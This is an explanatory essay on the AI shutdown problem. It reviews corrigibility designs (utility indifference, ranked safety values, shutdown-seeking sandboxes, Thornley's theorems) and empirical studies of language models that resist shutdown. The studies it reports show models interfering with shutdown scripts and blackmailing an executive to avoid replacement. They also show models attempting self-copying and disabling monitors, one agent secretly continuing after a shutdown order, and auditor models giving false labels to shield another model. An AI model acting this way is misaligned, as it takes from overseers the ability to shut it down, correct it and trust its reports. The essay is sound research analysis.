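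The right score changes as the robot works through its parcels. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed adjusting the agent's utility function so that the score is always right. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives a compensating term:

compensation = expected value without a press − expected value after a press

If shutdown is otherwise worth nothing, a robot with 100 points of work left gets 100 points when somebody presses the shutdown button, and a robot with 30 left gets 30. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) later described the same idea as giving an agent a reward equal to the difference between two expected values, so that it neither resists a change nor tries to bring it about.

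Armstrong's original example was an AI that people could destroy with explosives if it turned against them. Indifference wouldn't stop the AI from doing so, but the AI would have no reason to seize the detonator first.

The compensation doesn't remove the robot's other reasons to protect itself. If a storm wrecks the robot, it still loses 100 points from deliveries and gets no compensation for them. It also can't avoid that loss by getting somebody to press the button as the storm approaches, because the compensation is based on the points it could expect with the storm on its way.

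Holtman tested a compensating term in his simulated factory. The agent earned 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public would press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on the agent would lose 2 points for each petrol car. In any step, it could build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. Without compensation, it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when lobbying was powerful enough, the public never pressed the button. With compensation, it never lobbied, and it made petrol cars until the button was pressed and electric cars afterwards.

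The main weakness is that an indifferent agent acts more or less as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to maintain anything it needs only after a press. In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent was going to lose its ability to make electric cars at the tenth step. It could have prevented this by making one fewer petrol car, but it didn't, and it made nothing from that step on. Similarly, an indifferent courier robot wouldn't pay even a penny to mend a frayed wire in its off switch. It could even disable the switch if this helped its work. Holtman's agent would disable the button when doing so raised that step's production by 1 per cent.

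An indifferent agent may also build other agents that nobody can stop. Holtman reports that the designs Soares and colleagues examined failed the group's fourth requirement. His own remedy subtracts 10,000 points whenever the agent would be unable to do even a minimal job after the button is pressed. With this penalty, which works much like a constraint, the agent gave up the petrol car to protect its electric production. But it could still build an unstoppable machine that made only petrol engines, because the designers had told it to count only finished cars.

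Soares and colleagues are wary of penalties because an agent that still has a reason to deceive people will look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. Their objection has less force against Holtman's design, because the compensation has already removed the agent's reason to resist the button and the penalty mainly has to stop it from being careless.

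### Deference above the task

Another approach accepts that the task will give the agent a reason to protect itself, and puts the task at the bottom. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch available.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that are hard to reverse.
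5. Do the task.

Survival isn't on the list of goals. A robot with these goals may still want to stay intact so that it can deliver parcels, but that reason ranks fifth, below keeping the off switch available.

Nayebi builds the ranking out of weights, which works because he limits how much the task can be worth. Suppose the task score is always between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. The robot scores +1 on the first goal for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off, so waiting gains it 2 × 73 = 146 points. Acting at once could gain it at most 84 points on truthfulness, 41 on side effects and 20 on the task, or 145 in total, so the robot does better to wait for approval however valuable the parcel is. The weights work like a ranking here because the first score jumps from +1 to −1. If that score fell gradually, the robot could give up a little deference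 for a better delivery.

Nayebi proved that in a single round, an agent with suitable weights always waits for human approval, tells the truth and leaves its off switch as it was. If the agent learns its goals imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors. But waiting also ranks above reflexes, so a robot whose hand touches a live wire has to ask before pulling away, unless its designers treat the reflex as part of the hardware rather than as an action.

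Over many rounds, deference could itself become a reason to survive, since presumably a robot earns points for waiting only while it is running. Nayebi's theorem for many rounds requires every safety margin to be larger than anything that later rounds could add or take away. This is a very demanding condition. The margin for side effects is smaller than their weight, α₄, while later rounds can matter by as much as

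2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

The αs are the five weights, B is the limit on the task score, and γ is how much each round counts compared with the one before. Nayebi's other conditions make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times α₄, so γ has to be below 0.1. The guarantee therefore covers only a robot that values a parcel delivered in the next round less than a tenth as much as one delivered now, which would make it useless for running a warehouse.

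The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the goals. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Shutdown as the goal

Designers could also rank the task below shutdown rather than below deference. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing a useful task. This resembles the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues considered, except that the designers state the goal openly and provide a safe way to achieve it.

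Conitzer would put the AI inside two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one within the other, with an off button between them. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any ability that would worry the designers also lets the AI out. For example, the inner sandbox could open when anyone visited a particular web page. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages, could switch itself off immediately. A weaker AI can't reach the button, so it does its task. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) also describes the goal of being shut down as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

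If the ranking is strictly lexical, the AI has the same problem as the robot in the garage. Any chance of reaching the button outweighs all the useful work it could do, so it might spend all its time trying to escape. Conitzer expects that designers can get the AI to give up soon and work. Giving the goals weights instead of a strict ranking would do this. Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 points and an hour of work is worth 5. If an hour of trying to reach the button has a one in a thousand chance of success, it is worth only 1 point, so the AI works. If the AI becomes capable enough to have a 50 per cent chance, an hour of trying is worth 500 points, so it tries to reach the button.

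The designers also have to say what counts as shutdown. If any way of stopping counts, a courier robot might drive off a cliff, and a more powerful system might do much more damage. If only pressing the button counts, the AI might find a way to press it without shutting down. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

Soares and colleagues raise a more serious objection. An AI that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm so that people will press it. Conitzer adds that it might create other AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make the plan more likely to work. Goldstein and Robinson think manipulation is not so serious a problem. That seems right for an AI that can easily reach a button, since it has no need to frighten anyone. The danger comes from an AI that can frighten people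 but can't reach the button because, in Conitzer's terms, its inner sandbox is too strong. He also mentions promising to shut the AI down if it does its task reasonably well, which could make useful work its easiest way to get shut down.

Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI, based on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
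- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

He accepts that these are strong assumptions. The last may be the hardest to rely on, because a company whose AI keeps switching itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

### Thornley's three theorems

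The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the general reason these designs run into trouble. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. His First Theorem supposes that this choice affects only the chance of a press, and makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
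- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It doesn't mind which of two equally good prospects is more likely.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

According to the theorem, such an agent will try to prevent or cause a button press, depending on which it prefers, and will leave the button alone only if it has no preference.

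The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will often have a preference. It keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds "completeness", which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Under these assumptions, if the agent considers two prospects equal, anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other.

Thornley describes an agent that can run for a short or a long time and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. By the same reasoning, each short run can equal at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other pairings, of which there are at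 least 30, it has a preference about how long it runs, and so about whether the shutdown button is pressed.

The trouble of interfering with the button may not deter an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. The Third Theorem again assumes completeness and consistent preferences, and that the agent cares only about how well it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown comes. It concludes that such a patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. For example, suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and doesn't care about running for an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

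Any agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of Thornley's assumptions. Thornley points out that Armstrong's compensation violates the first. Nayebi's agent violates the third because it is rewarded for waiting, and his theorem for many rounds also requires the agent to be impatient. Conitzer accepts that the agent will try to get the button pressed and tries to make this safe.

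Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts they could be sure it had learned what they intended. An agent trained not to stop people from reaching the button might still hide its behaviour, persuade people not to press the button, build a decoy or make copies of itself that ignore the real button. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when it had much more to gain than it ever did in training. An impatient agent would give up less in order to interfere, but it would also be less useful.

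Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness, so that the agent can lack a preference between two options without considering them equal. For example, someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music probably won't be swayed by an extra £1 a year in law. If she considered the two careers equal, the extra pound would settle the choice.

One proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A courier robot trained this way prefers delivering 5 parcels to delivering 4, whether its owner switches it off at noon or in the evening. But it has no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends in the evening.

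Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner will press the button at noon. The robot can prevent this by jamming the button, which takes as long as delivering one parcel:

| | Switched off at noon | Switched off in the evening | Average parcels expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 parcels | 30 parcels | 20 |
| Jam the button | 9 parcels | 29 parcels | 29 |

An ordinary robot compares the averages and jams the button, because that guarantees it will run until the evening. Thornley's robot compares jamming with not jamming separately for a run that ends at noon and for one that ends in the evening. Jamming the button loses a parcel in both cases, so the robot leaves it alone. It ignores that jamming makes the longer run more likely.

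If a wreck counted as the end of a run, this robot would also ignore the chance of being wrecked by a storm, and wouldn't shelter. Its designers would have to define the end of a run as the moment somebody presses the button, so that the run of a robot wrecked at ten o'clock still lasts until noon or evening, with no more deliveries. The robot would then protect itself from storms but wouldn't try to stop its owner from pressing the button. However, it would have no more reason than Holtman's indifferent agent to give up a parcel to mend a broken button.

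## Whether language models value survival for itself

The designers of a courier robot can read its goal system to see whether they gave survival a value. Nobody can do this with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a huge amount of human writing and then adjust it by rewarding the answers they prefer. This produces billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a goal. Training may have given the model a tendency to protect itself that nobody intended, so researchers have to infer what it values from how it behaves.

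### Three tests

Suppose a courier robot has 100 points of deliveries left and its owner will switch it off for good unless it prevents this. The table gives the most points it would sacrifice to stay on:

| Situation | Survival has no value of its own | Survival is worth 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries unfinished | 100 | 150 |
| Deliveries finished | 0 | 50 |
| A replacement will make all the deliveries | 0 | 50 |
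| Deliveries unfinished, but accepting shutdown earns 120 points | 0 | 30 |

Self-preservation that is only a subgoal disappears when the work is finished, when a replacement has the same goals, or when accepting shutdown is a valuable enough part of the task. A robot that values survival for its own sake still resists shutdown in all three cases. Researchers can create similar situations for a language model and test whether it stops resisting.

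Each test can mislead. A robot that doesn't value survival for itself will still sacrifice up to 10 points to stay on if it predicts that its replacement will earn only 90 points from deliveries. If accepting shutdown earned 200 points, neither robot would resist, so the test would not detect that one of them values survival at 50 points.

A model's stated reasons for avoiding shutdown don't settle whether it values survival for itself. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown came up, the models argued against it, citing unfinished work, lost context and working relationships. Although self-preservation was the target of the training, these reasons sound like those of a system that protects itself only to be useful.

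The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios. In each, another model talked to them for up to eight turns, and a third model scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own survival, though it didn't deceive anyone or refuse to shut down. So training can produce this behaviour, but this result doesn't show that ordinary training does.

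### Palisade Research's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. In the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026). When Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models nearly always complied.

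A larger study by Palisade covered thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to comply. Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it managed to go on and answer further problems. An instruction in the user's message to accept shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

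The high rates of resistance without an instruction to accept shutdown are weak evidence that these models value survival for itself. Their only task was to solve the problems, and shutdown would have stopped them, so self-preservation as a subgoal was enough to make them resist. Resistance dropped to nearly zero once accepting shutdown became part of the task, which also fits a subgoal. Grok 4 is harder to explain because it usually kept resisting until Palisade used the strongest wording.

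Chin reports that Grok 4 still interfered in about 90 per cent of runs under the strengthened instruction, whereas Thorstad gives 2 per cent. Palisade put the instruction in the user's message in some runs and in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in others. The two figures may come from these different versions, but neither Chin nor Thorstad establishes this.

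Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, and called this "survival behaviour", according to Chin, who gives no rate for it. Permanent shutdown is worse for the task than temporary shutdown, so the extra resistance may not show that models value survival for itself. Suppose a model has ten problems left and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will restart it and let it finish. Shutdown would then leave an expected five problems unsolved, or all ten if the model learns that it will never run again. A better test would give the same warning after the model had finished the problems, when permanent shutdown could no longer affect the task.

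Thorstad accepts that the experiments are some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to inferring much more from a single task in which continuing to work did no significant harm, especially when most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. Palisade tried a different setting in December 2025, when it tested a robot. Chin reports that the robot also showed some resistance, which instructions reduced but did not eliminate.

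### Google DeepMind's reanalysis

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines a slightly modified version of Palisade's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect a set of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. When it asked for the third problem, it learned that its next request would shut it down, so complying meant failing to submit anything. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately:

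| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In many of the 93 per cent of runs without immediate compliance in the first version, the model tried to submit its answers early or save its results rather than prevent the shutdown. The third version also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore have come from correcting that mistake.

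OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been trying to complete what they took to be their main task. When Gemini didn't comply despite the advance warning, it always wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress.

In the last version the work is finished, and the models complied, as derived self-preservation predicts. The version with a replacement is less informative, because the instruction to accept shutdown had absolute priority. A model that ranked this instruction strictly above survival would comply however much it valued survival. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance under those instructions is probably below 0.3 per cent, but that doesn't measure what the model would prefer without them. Google DeepMind accepts that the results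 are compatible with a mild preference for survival.

Researchers could test for a mild preference by letting a model finish its work and then choose between stopping and waiting, with no instruction either way and nothing further to do. A model that valued survival even slightly should tend to wait, while one that didn't value it at all should have no consistent preference.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that unclear instructions were not really an alternative explanation. The commenter argued that the model recognises that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal, but that this isn't a strong enough reason for it to override an explicit instruction. Developers can block each unwanted action with another instruction, but the commenter expected this to work less well as models are trained on longer tasks.

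One of the investigators replied by distinguishing narrow from general self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its assigned task. In the general kind, training has inclined it to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The investigator thought the narrow kind, together with ordinary instruction-following, could explain all the results. The general kind might still exist, but this experiment gave no good reason to think so.

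Both sides can therefore agree that the models protected themselves to finish the maths, but they disagree about how reassuring this is. Narrow self-preservation is manageable if developers can reliably tell a model that accepting shutdown comes first. Otherwise, every new long task may give the model another reason to resist shutdown, even though it never values survival for itself.

"Ambiguity" also seems too weak a description of the second version. A babysitter told to let the children finish a film, but to turn it off if their father asks, wouldn't normally hide the remote control, though she might if she thought he was testing her ingenuity. Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. It did so in 33 per cent of the failures to comply without a warning and 89 per cent of those after a warning.

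### Replacement and conflicting goals

In the maths experiments, shutdown always threatened the model's task if it was unfinished. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested the threat of replacement separately from a conflict over goals. It gave sixteen models from several developers a business task and access to fictional emails at a simulated company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

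DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's summary of the study, reports that some models acted harmfully when their goals conflicted with the company's, even without a threat to their continued operation, and some did so when they faced only the threat. When the researchers removed both, the models acted ethically.

Models that behaved harmfully without a threat of replacement can't have been trying to survive, though they may have been protecting their assigned goal. Harmful behaviour when the threat is the only pressure is better evidence that a model values survival for itself. If the company still wants what the model wants, the replacement will presumably pursue the same goal, so the model shouldn't need to survive for that goal's sake. But the model might expect the replacement to do worse, or might not think about the replacement's goals at all.

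*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of a model's reasoning that suggests self-preservation was a subgoal. The model had the goal of serving American interests, and wrote that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". Given how the deliberately trained models explained themselves, this sample can't rule out that the model also valued survival for its own sake.

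Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 suggest that the strength of the assigned goal matters. Chin reports that when o1 had a strong goal and found that its developers planned to replace it, it tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests. It also tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent. Without strong instructions about its goal, attempts to disable oversight fell below 1 per cent. One would expect this drop if the model was protecting its goal, but the rates are so low that the experiment gives only limited support for that explanation.

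### Imitation of human writing

A language model may also resist shutdown because its training data includes many stories in which an AI does so, and it is continuing a familiar plot. This could look like a value for survival in all three tests, because a fictional AI that fears death may still fear it after finishing its work. But if this explanation is right, the behaviour should change when the model plays a different character.

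Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail: training had rewarded something like it by mistake, it had spread from other training, or safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations, with no tasks in which the model used tools on its own. They think that when the model faced an unfamiliar situation of that kind, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how an AI behaves.

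In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is only indirect evidence about whether language models value survival for itself. In another experiment, training models on both documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

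The imitation explanation predicts this, but it doesn't rule out that the model values its own survival, because training on stories with different values could weaken that value too. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing only the character while keeping the threat and the task the same. A value held by the model itself should persist across characters more than one that belongs to the role.

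A model that threatens somebody because it is playing an AI that wants to live does the same harm as a model that wants to live. The explanation matters for safety mainly because developers might need to prevent the two kinds of threat in different ways.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations much like those in their three tests, one of which was for blackmail. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning carefully about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and also improved behaviour in a broader assessment.

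### Awareness of being tested

A model's suspicion that the threat isn't real can either increase or reduce the resistance that researchers see. Gemini sometimes treated the shutdown message as a puzzle to get around. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, by contrast, Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning.

This makes a low score hard to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling that test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

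*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct check, in which researchers suppressed the internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that represented its awareness of being tested. Its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test, though it still didn't blackmail anyone in the great majority of runs.

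Researchers can sometimes identify a motive by changing one feature of a situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Why did my model do that* reports that such tests gave evidence against self-preservation as the reason DeepSeek's R1 model did worse than it could on a maths test. The investigators got the same main results with o3 but were less confident in them because they couldn't see all of its reasoning. A commenter disputed the conclusion about o3, and the investigators conceded that they had overstated part of it.

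*How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and hints in the environment can produce behaviour that looks like a motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and rates self-preservation in models up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that models preserve themselves. None of the studies scored highly on how well its results would apply to real use.

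### Judging a replacement from both sides

Many of these problems come from dramatic scenarios, so a more ordinary one may be more useful. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to decide whether a company should upgrade its software. Each model considered the same test scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The replacement always scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

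A cautious model might reject a small improvement because switching takes time and money, but it should then reject it in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model's answer changed to favour itself:

self-preservation rate = share of scenarios in which the model keeps the old system when it is the old system, but recommends the new one when it is the new one

The rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models brought up risks and switching costs that weren't in the scenario when they played the old system, and dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

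The bias was strongest when the two systems were nearly equal. A small value for survival would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's choices give each percentage point of improvement a weight of 1 and the model's own survival a weight of 2. The model will reject a replacement that is 1 percentage point better and accept one that is 3 percentage points better. An experiment in which shutdown has absolute priority would not detect a preference this weak.

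But a model could also change its answer because it is advocating for whichever system it represents, just as a salesperson who changes jobs may recommend the new employer's product without fearing for either firm's survival. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the systems as neutral outsiders. The neutral answers generally agreed more with those given in the role of the new system, which suggests that most of the inconsistency came from the models resisting replacement when they played the old system. For at least one model, gpt-oss-20b, the neutral answers were closer to the old system's when the improvement was small, so the model seems to have oversold the new system when playing that role.

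Migliarini and colleagues also added statements to the instructions of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering. The self-preservation rates were:

| Added statement | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also give its answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
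| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's benefit above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Describing the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one approximates the test where a replacement has the same goals. The bias fell in both versions, which may have happened because the model expected its goals to continue or because it treated the successor as itself. A cleaner test would describe an unrelated successor with identical goals.

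The instruction to accept replacement nearly eliminated the bias in the reasoning version, but left it at 32.1 per cent in the version without extended reasoning. Migliarini and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong tendency that competes with instructions. It could also mean that a model without extended reasoning applies instructions less consistently. The reasoning version's rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points before anyone added a statement, so its smaller changes may be partly due to chance.

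A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. When the researchers used real test results and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let almost any competitor replace it, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, though Claude scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap might reflect a preference for its own product family rather than concern for survival, since Gemini 3 Pro would replace it too.

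A sentence in a model's instructions can also change what the model appears to value. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models under threat made risky choices more often when researchers stressed the importance of the task, the model's own value or its long-term interests, and that each addition had this effect on every model tested. Stressing the task strengthens the model's reason to survive as a means of completing it, while stressing the model's own value comes close to giving it a separate reason to survive. An increase in risky choices after either addition therefore doesn't show which kind of reason the model had before.

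### Recent models and written policies

Lynch and colleagues tested models from 2026 for harmful behaviour in simulated jobs. In one run, an operator told an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro to finish its work and shut down. Although its instructions were to comply gracefully, the agent took steps to preserve itself. When the operator objected, it appeared to stop but continued in secret, writing that it would be "proactive about my own continuity".

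This run comes closer to showing that a model values survival for itself than anything in the maths experiments, because accepting shutdown was part of the job and the agent was already winding up its work. But it is one run from a search designed to find striking failures. Lynch and colleagues based the scenario on a real incident in which an AI agent published an attack on a person who had rejected its work, so the agent may have been continuing the story of a rebellious AI. In 12 of 20 runs of a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned that it might be in a test.

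In another experiment by the same group, a model acting as an auditor had to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. When the auditor learned that an accurate label would lead to training that removed the other model's willingness to refuse, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed only the consequences of the labels, the auditors labelled accurately in all 30 runs. The auditors seem to have been protecting the other model's values, since neither label threatened their own survival.

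Developers have begun to write down how they want models to behave in conflicts like these. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, while Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, according to Lynch and colleagues. Under its constitution, Claude should not deceive the people it works for or secretly sabotage their work, and it should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude thinks it should depart from their wishes, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

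Under these rules, a Claude model could object to being replaced and say so, but it couldn't lie or sabotage the work to prevent it. The rules limit what the model may do whatever its motive, so they apply equally whether it values survival for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

After the training on ethical advice, a model in the blackmail scenario considered several ways to prevent its decommissioning, then decided to comply. It wrote that the company had made a legitimate decision, and that a conflict with its own goals didn't justify unethical resistance. Anthropic wanted this behaviour, but a model can learn what Claude is supposed to believe without believing it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on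 the blackmail test.
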